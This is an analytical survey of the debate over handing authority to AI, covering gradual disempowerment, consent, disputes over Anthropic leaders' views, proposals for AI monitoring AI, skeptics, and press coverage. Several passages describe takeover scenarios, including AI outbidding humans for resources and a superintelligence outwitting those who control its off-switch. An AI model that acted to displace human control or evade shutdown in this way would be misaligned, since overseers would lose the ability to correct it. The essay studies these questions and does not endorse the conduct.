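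Competition would drive the change. A company can copy an AI worker for the cost of the computing, but it has to train each human separately, and labour law adds to the cost of employing people. Companies that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to those that didn't. People would stop learning skills they expected AI to take over, which would increase the need for AI. Kulveit and colleagues presented a simplified model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising pay in the early years would be poor evidence that workers were safe.

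Governments have depended on people for taxes, soldiers, labour and everyday compliance with the law. Kulveit and colleagues argued that this dependence gave states a reason to educate their citizens and extend political rights, and that it helped turn South Korea and Taiwan from autocracies into democracies. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have much less reason to listen to its citizens. Cruel regimes in the past still needed people, so they could fail them only so badly before collapsing. Destructive ideologies faced the same limit because they needed living believers to spread them, and AI could remove that limit in both cases.

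Each loss would make the others worse. A government might try to protect jobs, but companies that profited from replacing workers would have more money to influence it and public opinion. People might end up comfortable but without influence, much as Indigenous artists in North America produce more elaborate work than ever while their cultures remain marginal within modern states. In the worse case, AI would outbid humans for land and energy, as Moravec expected robots to do, and people would either be fed and housed like "cattle in an industrial farm" or go unfed.

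Oil states offer a partial test of this argument because their governments can fund themselves from oil instead of taxes. The Gulf monarchies fit the argument well, since they give their citizens generous benefits but little say in government. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions built beforehand can survive when a state needs its people less. But Norway still needs its people to run its hospitals and army, while the argument concerns a state that doesn't need its people at all.

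*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while humans lose their power, an assumption that could turn out to be wrong. AI companies need investors, electricity and customers with money to spend, and voters who were losing their livelihoods might interrupt all three, which would give people a chance to change course. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that people could not count on coordinating in time, though they acknowledged that nobody, themselves included, had a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

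This account is a stronger objection to the modest versions of handover than to Alexander's "God". If AI runs public services while companies and states go on competing, the pressures Kulveit and colleagues describe remain, even if each AI is aligned with its designers' wishes. A single benevolent ruler with no rivals would not need an incentive to look after people. But people would depend entirely on its goodwill, with no vote or strike to fall back on if they had misjudged it.

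### Consent and self-government

Teslo's main objection would apply even if the AI governed well. She could not see what democracy would mean under such a ruler, or where most of humanity would get to consent to it. She also found no satisfying answer to how people would remain useful to one another. She told *The New York Times* that reducing human agency had become a stated goal of technology for the first time, an inversion of Silicon Valley's founding myth.

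A defender could reply that nobody consents to being born under an ordinary government either, but people can change that government or leave the country. Handover to AI is extremely unpopular with the public, so its supporters would probably lose a referendum. Even a large majority in favour could consent only for itself, and the people who would live under the arrangement for centuries could neither vote on it nor reverse it. A vote for permanent rule by AI has the defect that John Stuart Mill saw in selling oneself into slavery. He argued in *On Liberty* that a person may not do so, because the sale gives up the freedom that would justify it.

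Jack Despain Zhou, who writes the newsletter Tracing Woodgrains, had mostly stayed out of arguments about AI until his daughter was about to be born. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) wrote "I do not consent" and listed the things that had changed his mind, including Alexander's essay, Elon Musk's post about the biological boot loader, and a conference speaker with slides obviously written by the AI model Claude.

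Zhou argued that no complex mind has a single will. People, societies and AIs are all made up of competing wishes. Humanity therefore has no settled set of wishes that an AI could look up and carry out, which is also an objection to coherent extrapolated volition. Some wishes will go unmet whatever anyone does, and a permanent peace would leave those wishes unmet forever. He concluded that nobody can trust any single force with authority over all those wills. Like the philosopher Bernard Williams, he denied that anyone can speak for humanity without taking a particular point of view.

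Alexander could accept much of this. Human governments also disappoint some of their citizens, and an imperfect AI might disappoint fewer. Zhou's strongest point is about permanence. A party that loses an election has a reason to accept defeat because it can win the next one, but the losers under an AI that no one could challenge could only hope that the AI would change its decisions.

Zhou also wanted a future that allows people to perfect themselves, not one that claims to solve all their problems. This objection would apply even to a flawless AI. Its strength is less clear, because people enjoy learning the piano although others play far better, and they might still enjoy improving themselves under an AI government. Running a country is different from playing the piano, though, because part of the point is that the decisions are real. Zhou allowed for a happier ending, in which a machine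 given the pen that writes humanity's story would remember what people had written and hand it back.

### The dispute over Amodei

In November 2026, Mills reported, citing unnamed sources, that a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. She also reported that some employees agreed that people would, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority. Anthropic replied that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often spoken in favor of human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

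Amodei replied on X the next day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). He said that society should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. He did not address the earlier remarks that Mills had collected.

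Most of those remarks concern delegation. In February 2026 he said that people would want to "turn it over" to AI where lives or safety were at stake, but the same could be said of an autopilot. In 2024 he predicted that AIs would lead research projects and order humans around, though a university that allowed this could presumably end it. He had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* comes closer to handover. It describes one possible economy in which AIs distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in humans. Deciding everyone's income would give the AIs a large part of a government's power, though the essay adds that their judgement could derive from human values.

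The most quoted evidence is an Anthropic slide that described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, traced it to a 2023 presentation, doubted that it had gone through full corporate approval and noted that the words were not Amodei's. He found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. He also thought Mills's framing uncharitable, since anyone who uses AI to write code already lets it make some decisions.

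Connor Williams (2026) argued in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, a post of 5 December, that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have endorsed it much more explicitly. He added that the view is mainstream in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good by calculation and has many adherents in AI safety, and that the movement is especially influential at Anthropic.

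The views of Amodei's colleagues matter because they train the models and may decide how much authority to give them. Those views are weaker evidence of what he believes, and his colleagues don't all agree. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who joined Anthropic in 2024, has disavowed what Dean Ball of OpenAI calls the "silent consensus" for handover. But the claim Amodei denied was an extreme one. Someone could reject the surrender of free will and still expect AI to make most of the important decisions. His test of legitimacy also seems to permit a handover the public had freely chosen.

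Amodei's rivals had their own reasons to argue against giving AI control. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman called losing all agency and control in exchange for a cure for cancer "a terrible sales pitch". Amodei retorted that some chief executives keep saying AI should be just a tool but do nothing different in their products.

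The work that companies give AI in their own laboratories may be better evidence than these statements. Amodei wrote that Anthropic did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously and that "we may want limits", but he did not say where they should lie. Anthropic stated in the filing for its stock market listing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September and that each version speeds up work on the next. People still direct that work, so it remains delegation. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, wants companies to report to the government how much of the process they have automated, which would make it easier to notice if people stopped directing it.

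### Is there a stable alternative?

Mowshowitz dislikes handover but doubts that its critics have anything better. Every alternative he has seen is either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligence. He thinks most AI companies know that people don't want handover but, lacking another solution, talk vaguely about democracy and hope that wiser AIs will help them find one.

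Competition is one reason to expect instability. Suppose every country builds superintelligence and promises to keep humans in charge of it. A country whose generals or ministers must approve each decision will act more slowly than one that trusts its machines, so every country has a reason to loosen its promise a little before the others do. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon similarly said that organisations converge on giving more of themselves to the machines, whatever their original goal.

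Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked on alignment at OpenAI, has proposed an alternative in which people use AI to monitor and control other AI. Aligned systems would stay ahead of misaligned ones and use that lead to keep them too weak to endanger the world. Barak thinks that on the present path this will fail and people will quickly lose control. Mowshowitz replied that the plan needs a cap on the rate of progress and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

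According to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026), Amodei proposed in September 2026 that the industry slow down without stopping. His plan called for outside evaluators inside the leading companies, coordination among companies in democracies and eventually a global agreement that included China. Altman and Musk endorsed the idea within hours, and Donald Trump rejected it. A slower pace would give Barak's monitors more time, but people would still need to work out how to stay in charge at the end.

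Parekh (2026), in *AI: 'Handoverism'. Who Decides?*, instead rejected the idea that one AI, one company or one capital must decide. He expected billions of AIs and an endless contest over how to govern them. This would avoid Zhou's permanent losers. But Kulveit and colleagues expect people to gradually lose their influence in a world of many competing AIs, so Parekh would still need a way to keep humans in the contest.

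Mowshowitz's exception also has to be stable. *AI 2040* includes a "Plan S" in which the world freezes AI's abilities but lets chip factories keep growing under regulation. A reader objected that if the freeze ended after several decades of better chips, superintelligence would arrive much faster than it would have before. The reader wanted governments to cut the number of chips and factories and ban research into more efficient ones, so that anyone who broke the agreement would take as long as possible to catch up.

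## The case that the question is the wrong one

Nearly all supporters of succession, merger and handover expect machines to surpass people, though they disagree about what should happen then. Other writers reject the question. Around 2000, some computer scientists denied that machines were on course to rival human minds. The philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to calling AI "superhuman" because she thinks the word reduces being human to performing tasks. Critics of the AI industry argue that talk of machine successors hides the people who own and direct the machines.

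### Faster chips and bad software

The Stanford panel of April 2000 had no serious doubters, but two spoke up before the end of the year. Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's computer science laboratory, opposed Joy's call for relinquishment partly because he saw none of the critical technologies for machine intelligence on the horizon. In his MIT Technology Review column he wrote that faster chips would not be smarter, just as people don't get smarter by moving their arms faster. He also argued that engineers are bad at foreseeing the results of their work. One of his examples was the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, which the Pentagon had paid for so that its contractors could share expensive computers. Nobody had expected it to lead to the Web. But this argument also weakens his own prediction that intelligent machines were nowhere in sight.

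In *One Half a Manifesto*, the virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier (2000) accepted that a computer a million times faster than his own might be a cheap consumer product in about 30 years, but he thought software was hardly improving at all. Ten years earlier, his laptop had taken an hour to index its files for searching, and his new, much faster one took all night. One reason was that doubling the size of a problem usually more than doubles the work. Another was that programs are brittle and fail outright instead of adapting, so programmers spend much of their time working around old code.

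Some of his colleagues hoped that software would overcome these difficulties by evolving, perhaps once a neural network, a program loosely modelled on the connections between brain cells, grew large enough to rewrite its own operating system. Lanier answered that in every known case, the parts of a system that change fast can't change very much. Germs adapt quickly to new drugs but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. He expected "a planet of helpdesks", where almost everyone would have a job keeping the computers running.

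AI has overtaken most of these predictions. Dertouzos was right that speed alone doesn't produce intelligence, because engineers also had to learn how to train large neural networks on enormous amounts of text. Once they had, more computing power did make AI more capable. Mukunda (2026) recounted in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* that OpenAI's models went in three years from being good at grade-school arithmetic to solving the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had defeated mathematicians since the 1930s. The solution took them 88 hours. Lanier had seen no evidence that people could write software capable of designing better software, but Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code.

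AI's progress at writing software also weakens a reassurance that Lanier offered. He called the annoying faults of computers "the best insurance our species has", because bad software would make it slow and expensive to do anything drastic with biology or nanotechnology.

Other parts of his essay have lasted better. He pointed out that a computer can seem clever because people have made themselves stupid to accommodate it, as Americans do when they take out loans they don't need to get a better rating from credit-scoring software. That can't explain a mathematical proof, whose validity doesn't depend on how people behave, but it may explain some of the everyday trust people place in AI. He also doubted that people could recognise a superior being if they built one, and advised anyone who disagreed to visit a dog show and watch people assess their pets. Dan Faggella's plan to hand the future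 only to a worthy successor depends on people being able to recognise one.

Lanier mainly concluded that particular people will be responsible for whatever happens. "There is no difference between machine autonomy and the abdication of human responsibility," he wrote. He is right that people build data centres deliberately. But people can start something they can't stop, and knowing who was responsible would then be little help.

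### Pinker and Alexander

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander, the blogger who defended handover, had a similar argument in September 2026. Alexander was tired of hearing that people who fear AI are paranoid, and challenged Pinker to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined, saying that such debates are a spectator sport and a poor way to find the truth. He apologised for any offence but still thought most of the doom scenarios preposterous.

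Pinker's first argument was that these scenarios treat intelligence as an amount of power, extrapolated from animals to dull humans to clever humans to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October that he needed nothing so elaborate. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will pass humans. He expects progress to level off eventually but sees no compelling reason for it to stop just below the human level. He also reminded Pinker that in 2022 AI models could not reliably say how many trophies were on a table after someone had put down two and then one more.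 Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome such failures, but GPT-4 overcame them.

Pinker can be right about what intelligence is even if he guessed badly. No amount of thinking will show whether a new drug is safe, so even a brilliant machine would have to run a trial. But human scientists face the same limit, and a machine that designed better experiments and ran them faster would surpass them without knowing everything. Pinker's argument therefore counts against an omniscient machine, which is much more than most people mean by superintelligence. Gautam Mukunda's objection, that learning gets harder the more you know, is a reason to expect progress to slow, but not to stop below the human level.

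One of Alexander's weaker arguments is that AI has something like general intelligence, because the models that are best at translating are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics. But he was comparing generations, from GPT-2 to GPT-6, and almost anything that improves in several ways over time will show this pattern. New cars are faster, safer and more economical than old ones, but that doesn't show that a single general factor explains all three improvements. Alexander doesn't need the claim about general intelligence, since his case requires only that the abilities that matter keep improving. Even then, he has shown only that machines will surpass people, which doesn't establish that they will displace them.

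In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker answered the fear of a malevolent and unstoppable computer with "don't build one". Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, treat this as part of a wider argument that humanity will pass several checkpoints at which it can still stop. They think the checkpoints before anyone builds a superintelligence are much more useful than later ones, such as the chance to switch it off, because a superintelligence could persuade or outwit the people who control the switch. On this reading, Pinker's advice is sound, but people have to follow it before they know exactly what they are building.

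On 23 November, Pinker (2026) returned to the subject in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, beginning with *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander had helped to write. In one of its endings, a superintelligence kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker noted that Alexander had put the chance of AI causing human extinction at between one in five and one in three, and dismissed such figures as "moods with decimal points". Robbins (2026) picked out that phrase in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a mock verdict on the exchange. Robbins also noted that both men think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it, and that neither wants a ban.

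### What "superhuman" leaves out

Vallor's objection would stand even if Alexander were right about every future model. At a machine learning conference in September 2023, she asked the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. "Aren't *we* more than that?" she recalled asking. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) argued that the word "superhuman" makes people value their own agency less and obscures what they care about in being human. She agreed with Bengio that it is dangerous to put unreliable AI in charge of weapons or vital infrastructure, and that governments urgently need to control it, but she didn't think making that case required calling it superhuman.

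OpenAI's charter illustrates her complaint. It defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A father who sits up all night with a sick child does nothing that counts under this definition. Someone who measures people this way has accepted much of the successionists' case, because a machine that does every paid task better then looks like a better human.

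Vallor's argument works well against successionists who care mostly about intelligence, such as Guillaume Verdon and Hugo de Garis, but less well against Faggella, who wants conscious machines. Vallor says an AI tool is "dark inside", which may be true of present systems, but her case would be weaker against a machine that had feelings.

Vallor's argument also does not show that people are safe. Neither Moravec's robots nor the AI in Nate Soares's parable would need empathy or feelings to get rid of people. Vallor could reply that people who think of themselves as slow machines will be more willing to step aside for fast ones. That is plausible, and it would make describing people as machines one cause of their displacement, though probably a smaller one than competition between companies.

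In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that AI doesn't think or reason as humans do and that researchers need better ways to measure what it can do. If so, a model that passes a bar exam may lack abilities that people take for granted in a human lawyer.

In a November 2025 talk, Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, said that superintelligence had existed for thousands of years in collective systems, and that the mistake was to separate AI from people (Harvard Gazette, *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, 2025). Collectives such as companies and states can do things that no individual could, but they have always needed people to run them. Kulveit and colleagues fear gradual disempowerment because AI could end that need.

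### Who owns the successor

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks the whole subject serves AI companies. In his December 2025 essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, he pointed out that the people predicting superintelligence most loudly are the ones building it. He argued that by warning of extinction, they present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, who need vast investment and little regulation. By calling the technology inevitable, they avoid the question of whether anyone should build it. He wrote that when they say nobody can stop progress, they mean "you can't stop us".

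His best example is the attempt by OpenAI's board to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023 over doubts about his candour. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Within days he was reinstated and most of the board had left. Microsoft had no formal control over the board, but it had invested billions of dollars in the company. The episode is good evidence about who directs AI, whether or not superintelligence ever arrives.

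O'Sullivan also claimed that the shift of attention to distant catastrophe is "neither accidental nor benign". The claim that it is not accidental is hard to defend. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, found that Dario Amodei was debating the risk in 2013, before he worked in the technology industry. Many of those most worried have no company to promote. Alexander cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. Other worried people, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, risked or gave up large sums by leaving AI companies.

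An executive may, however, sincerely fear superintelligence and also find that the fear helps to raise money. Interests within the industry also differ. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argued that, to keep AI unregulated, industry insiders and political groups had been promoting the claim that safety fears are a "psyop". Who gains from talk of the danger is therefore a poor way to judge it, because there are people who gain on both sides.

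O'Sullivan is more persuasive when he asks who should decide. People don't need to understand how a neural network learns to judge whether the police should use software to predict crime. He wants workers to have a say in the software that manages them, citizens' assemblies with real authority over contentious uses of AI, and public or cooperative ownership of some of the computers. He also suggests requiring developers to show that their systems are safe before release, and limiting the most dangerous research through international agreements. He says none of this depends on whether superintelligence arrives. But the last two proposals are close to what the signatories of the *Statement on Superintelligence* want, and many of them signed because they fear the outcome he considers a distraction.

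### TESCREAL

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, and Émile Torres, the critic of merger, looked for where the wish to build such machines came from. They coined the term TESCREAL in 2023, according to *TESCREAL*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Broadly, these movements hope to transcend human limits through technology, to improve reasoning, or to do the most good, including for people in the far future.

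In the paper that DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces, Gebru and Torres argue that the TESCREAL ideologies motivate much of the race to build AGI and descend from eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock by controlling who has children. They conclude that researchers should build systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test for safety, rather than one system meant to do everything. This advice doesn't depend on the history. Engineers can test a program that reads X-rays by giving it X-rays, but they can't test a universal machine the same way because nobody can list everything it might do.

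In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asked whether the label is informative. It groups Ray Kurzweil, who looks forward to merging with machines, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to stop companies from building superintelligence. If beliefs from the same bundle lead one person to build superintelligence and another to campaign against it, those beliefs alone can't explain why companies are building it. Gebru and Torres could reply that both men still picture a future in which superintelligence decides everything. That is true, and it may help explain why both sides neglect more ordinary uses of AI. But the history of these movements can't show that superintelligence is impossible or harmless.

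### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offered a less suspicious alternative in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming humanity's successors. The essay distinguishes between inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting people to adopt them. Invention may be fast, but adoption usually takes decades. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners reorganized their buildings and work around them, which took a generation or more. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes can kill, and they expect much of people's work to consist of supervising AI.

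*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls one broad family of views the "replacement doctrine". Its adherents think AI will take over some or most human tasks but will not end civilisation or overturn the existing economic order. Some expect machines to do nearly all the work while people take part in the economy as owners and consumers. The name can mislead, because it refers to replacing workers, not humanity.

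The mathematical results of 2026 do not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because a proof is evidence of what AI can do but little evidence of how fast hospitals or courts will adopt it. AI laboratories took a few years at most to adopt AI for their own programming, which is harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to explain. They could fairly answer that software companies are unusually quick to adopt software.

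Narayanan and Kapoor disagree most with Kulveit and colleagues over whether supervising AI is profitable. Narayanan and Kapoor think companies have commercial reasons to keep AI under control, because badly controlled systems make expensive errors. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that supervise AI closely to lose out to competitors. Both views can be true at different times. A supervisor saves money while AI makes frequent mistakes, but once the supervisor makes more mistakes than the machine, the company has a reason to remove the supervisor.

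### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

O'Sullivan's most testable claim is that fear of superintelligence draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. He cited warehouse workers whose handheld devices time their movements, and moderators, mostly in poorer countries, who suffer trauma from viewing violent and abusive material so that AI can learn to filter it. *Nature* had made the same charge in a 2023 editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. The editorial called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and asked for serious discussion of actual risks.

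Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk makes ordinary people less concerned about AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. One group read five news headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, a second read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The items were real news rewritten by ChatGPT in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

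Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how great their impact would be. If the charge of distraction were right, people who had read about extinction should have cared less about immediate harms. The table gives the difference in average ratings between them and the control group.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
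|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

*Statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

The headlines about extinction made people more worried about extinction and, if anything, slightly more likely to think AI could cause immediate harm. Only the drop of 0.42 in the second study supports the charge, but it narrowly missed significance after correction and did not recur in the larger third study. Participants in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

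This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about politics, because a participant can rate both dangers highly, while parliaments have limited time and foundations have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human, also finds that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

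Swoboda and colleagues examined that wider question and found the charge largely unsupported. They noted that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems while vetoing one aimed at catastrophic risks. Interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown, judging by internet searches and funding. They also doubted that talk of extinction had caused the boom in AI investment, since the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear. They accepted that some trade-offs are real. One of the researchers works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, so they are not neutral, but anyone can check the laws they cite.

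O'Sullivan and Swoboda et al. draw opposite conclusions from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Swoboda et al. note that it dealt with bias, fraud and job losses, while O'Sullivan notes that it placed its strictest duties on the developers of the largest future models. Both descriptions are accurate. But to show that worry about extinction was a distraction, O'Sullivan would need reason to think that the order would otherwise have done more for warehouse workers, when it might just have been shorter.

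## How the press has framed the question since 2000

Few people have read Moravec or the philosophers who answer him. Most have come across the question in newspapers, on television or online, where for many years the coverage was mostly cheerful news about useful machines.

### Thirty years of *The New York Times*

The longest record, *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017), covers a single newspaper, with more than 3 million articles that *The New York Times* published between January 1986 and May 2016. Fast and Horvitz searched these for paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot" and found more than 8,000.

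Fast and Horvitz then paid three people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to rate how closely each paragraph concerned AI and how optimistic it was about AI's future. The raters also marked which of eight hopes and seven concerns appeared in it. These included better medicine, lost jobs, merging with machines (in a good or bad way) and a "singularity" that would either benefit people or kill or replace them. Fast and Horvitz discarded paragraphs that had little to do with AI, grouped the rest by article and adjusted for changes in how much the newspaper published each year.

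Coverage of AI fell after 1987, when enthusiasm for the field collapsed, reached its lowest point in 1995, and began to rise steeply in late 2009. Over the whole period, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. But the share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled from its level in the 1980s. Fears about jobs and about machines without morals also grew, as did hopes for medicine.

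The tripling started from a low base, since the collection contains only 231 mentions of loss of control. It also depends on a generous rule that counted a concern if at least one of three readers marked it. Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on paragraphs about military uses and found that about one in five of the paragraphs it counted did not express the concern, but requiring two readers to agree would have missed 41% of those that did. Wrongly counted paragraphs would exaggerate the trend only if they became more common over time.

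The list itself is a bigger limitation. It illustrated loss of control with Skynet, the computer that attacks humanity in *The Terminator*, and with the film *Ex Machina*. Readers with these in mind would notice a robot revolt more easily than the slow dependence on machines that Kaczynski described. The list also had no entry for the view that it would be good for machines to replace people, so an article sympathetic to Moravec would have been hard to classify.

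One newspaper can show what a large, educated and mostly American readership could read, but not what those readers believed or what everyone else was reading. To check for the trend outside the newspaper, Fast and Horvitz trained a program on their newspaper paragraphs to recognise fear of losing control and ran it on every post about artificial intelligence on the discussion site Reddit from 2010 to 2015. The fear became more common there too. Reddit's users are not a representative sample of the public, but the result makes it less likely that the trend came only from the choices of the newspaper's editors.

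### After 2016

Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, extended the record to 2018 with a study of five major American newspapers. Like other researchers of the time, they found much more coverage of productivity and efficiency than of ethics or regulation, according to a later review by Piper and Pearman (2026), *The Many Morals of AI*.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compares news coverage in the six months before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Earlier researchers had relied heavily on *The New York Times*, so the study used 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, including the BBC, Fox News, the *Daily Mail* and *The Times of India*. Software sorted 49,120 sentences mentioning AI by the kind of situation they described, such as a warning or a risk.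 Two people then read 400 of the sentences about danger, half from each period. Ranges in the table show the two readers' separate counts.

| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Articles on AI per month | 132 | 842 |
| Articles containing language of danger | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Danger sentences in which AI is the source of the danger | 31–35% | 64–67.5% |
| Danger sentences about a broad or unspecified threat from AI | 13–16% | 28–30.5% |

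About 50 articles a month touched on danger before ChatGPT and about 377 afterwards (the product of the first two rows). Much of the new alarm was about fraud, cheating in exams and other abuses, which have little to do with machines inheriting the earth. Coverage of broad threats, which are closer to that question, roughly doubled. Some of the change may come from a different mix of outlets, because Fox News and the Indian sites contributed very little to the earlier period.

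More prestigious newspapers were also wary of AI, though mostly of its present effects. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) found in *Disappointment or hype?* that three leading American dailies wrote cautiously about AI and paid more attention to everyday uses and current effects than to speculative futures. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes research on *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* between June 2020 and September 2023, which found their reporting more critical than people had assumed. A regular reader of such newspapers could therefore see much criticism of AI without coming across the idea that machines might inherit the earth.

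English-language news coverage of AI has been warier in North America than in China, India and the Middle East. Piper and Pearman used two AI models to extract the moral of each of 8,924 articles about AI, published by 12 news organisations in these regions between January 2022 and September 2024. The morals of North American articles were more often about risk, greed, exploitation and bias, and less often about progress or cooperation. About 33% of North American articles on AI were negative, compared with 13 to 15% in the other regions. But in a comparison group of North American articles on other subjects, an even larger share, 41%, were negative.

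In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, a critic of technology coverage asked several reporters why the panic over AI was so much more extreme than the one over social media. One answered that AI could potentially do far more than Facebook, and that people understood this intuitively. He may be right about readers, but Piper and Pearman's comparison suggests that much of the gloom in North American coverage would be there whatever the subject.

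### Tool, sales pitch, conqueror, heir or god

Counting the hopes and fears in news stories does not show what role the machine plays in each story. That role matters because it influences which questions people think to ask.

In a 2010 article that Fast and Horvitz quoted, *The New York Times* reported that experts expected smart machines to "tutor students, assist surgeons and safely drive cars". The article presented these machines as tools. In *Public vs Media Opinion on Robots*, Javaheri, Moghadamnejad and colleagues (2019) found that news from 2011 to 2018 also presented robots as tools, although the typical robot changed from a factory machine to a household helper. Readers of such stories ask whether the tool works and is safe, but they have little reason to ask who will be in charge once it makes most of the decisions.

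Stories about tools can turn into sales pitches. In 2006 the same newspaper said the search engine Accoona used "a heavy dose of artificial intelligence" to find results that Google might miss. Accoona closed two years later. Vicsek and colleagues found that articles were still more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own products. Readers who recognise a pitch learn to ask who profits, which is useful but can also lead them to dismiss a true claim because somebody gains from it.

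The machine appeared in the press as a possible conqueror in 2016, when AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) describes a comparison of 27 Chinese and 30 American newspaper articles about the match, in which the Chinese articles more often presented the program as no threat. Because a match has a winner and a loser, readers ask who will win and when, and they may not notice people giving machines authority without a contest.

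Sigal Samuel's 2026 Vox article about people who want AI to replace humanity introduced many readers to the idea of machines as humanity's heirs. That idea naturally raises the question of whether machines deserve to inherit the earth. The fact that most people alive today have not chosen a successor is easier to overlook.

Mills's report of November 2026 brought the Anthropic slide about a "utopia ruled by god in a box" to a wide audience. When people think of AI as a god, they wonder whether it will be kind. They are less likely to think about the electricity supply, shareholders and courts that still constrain the companies trying to build it.

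### From Hawking to the open letters

In December 2014 the BBC interviewed the physicist Stephen Hawking, partly about new software that predicted the words he wanted to use, since motor neurone disease had left him unable to speak. He also said that full artificial intelligence would "take off on its own" and redesign itself ever faster, and that it "could spell the end of the human race".

Five years later, Javaheri and colleagues still cited the last phrase in a study largely concerned with home robots and other gadgets. Hawking's fear was news in itself because he was perhaps the most famous scientist alive, though he was not an AI researcher and readers of Joy's essay had heard the argument before. He strengthened an existing trend. One of Fast and Horvitz's examples of concern about losing control is a 2009 article on computer scientists debating whether to limit their own research.

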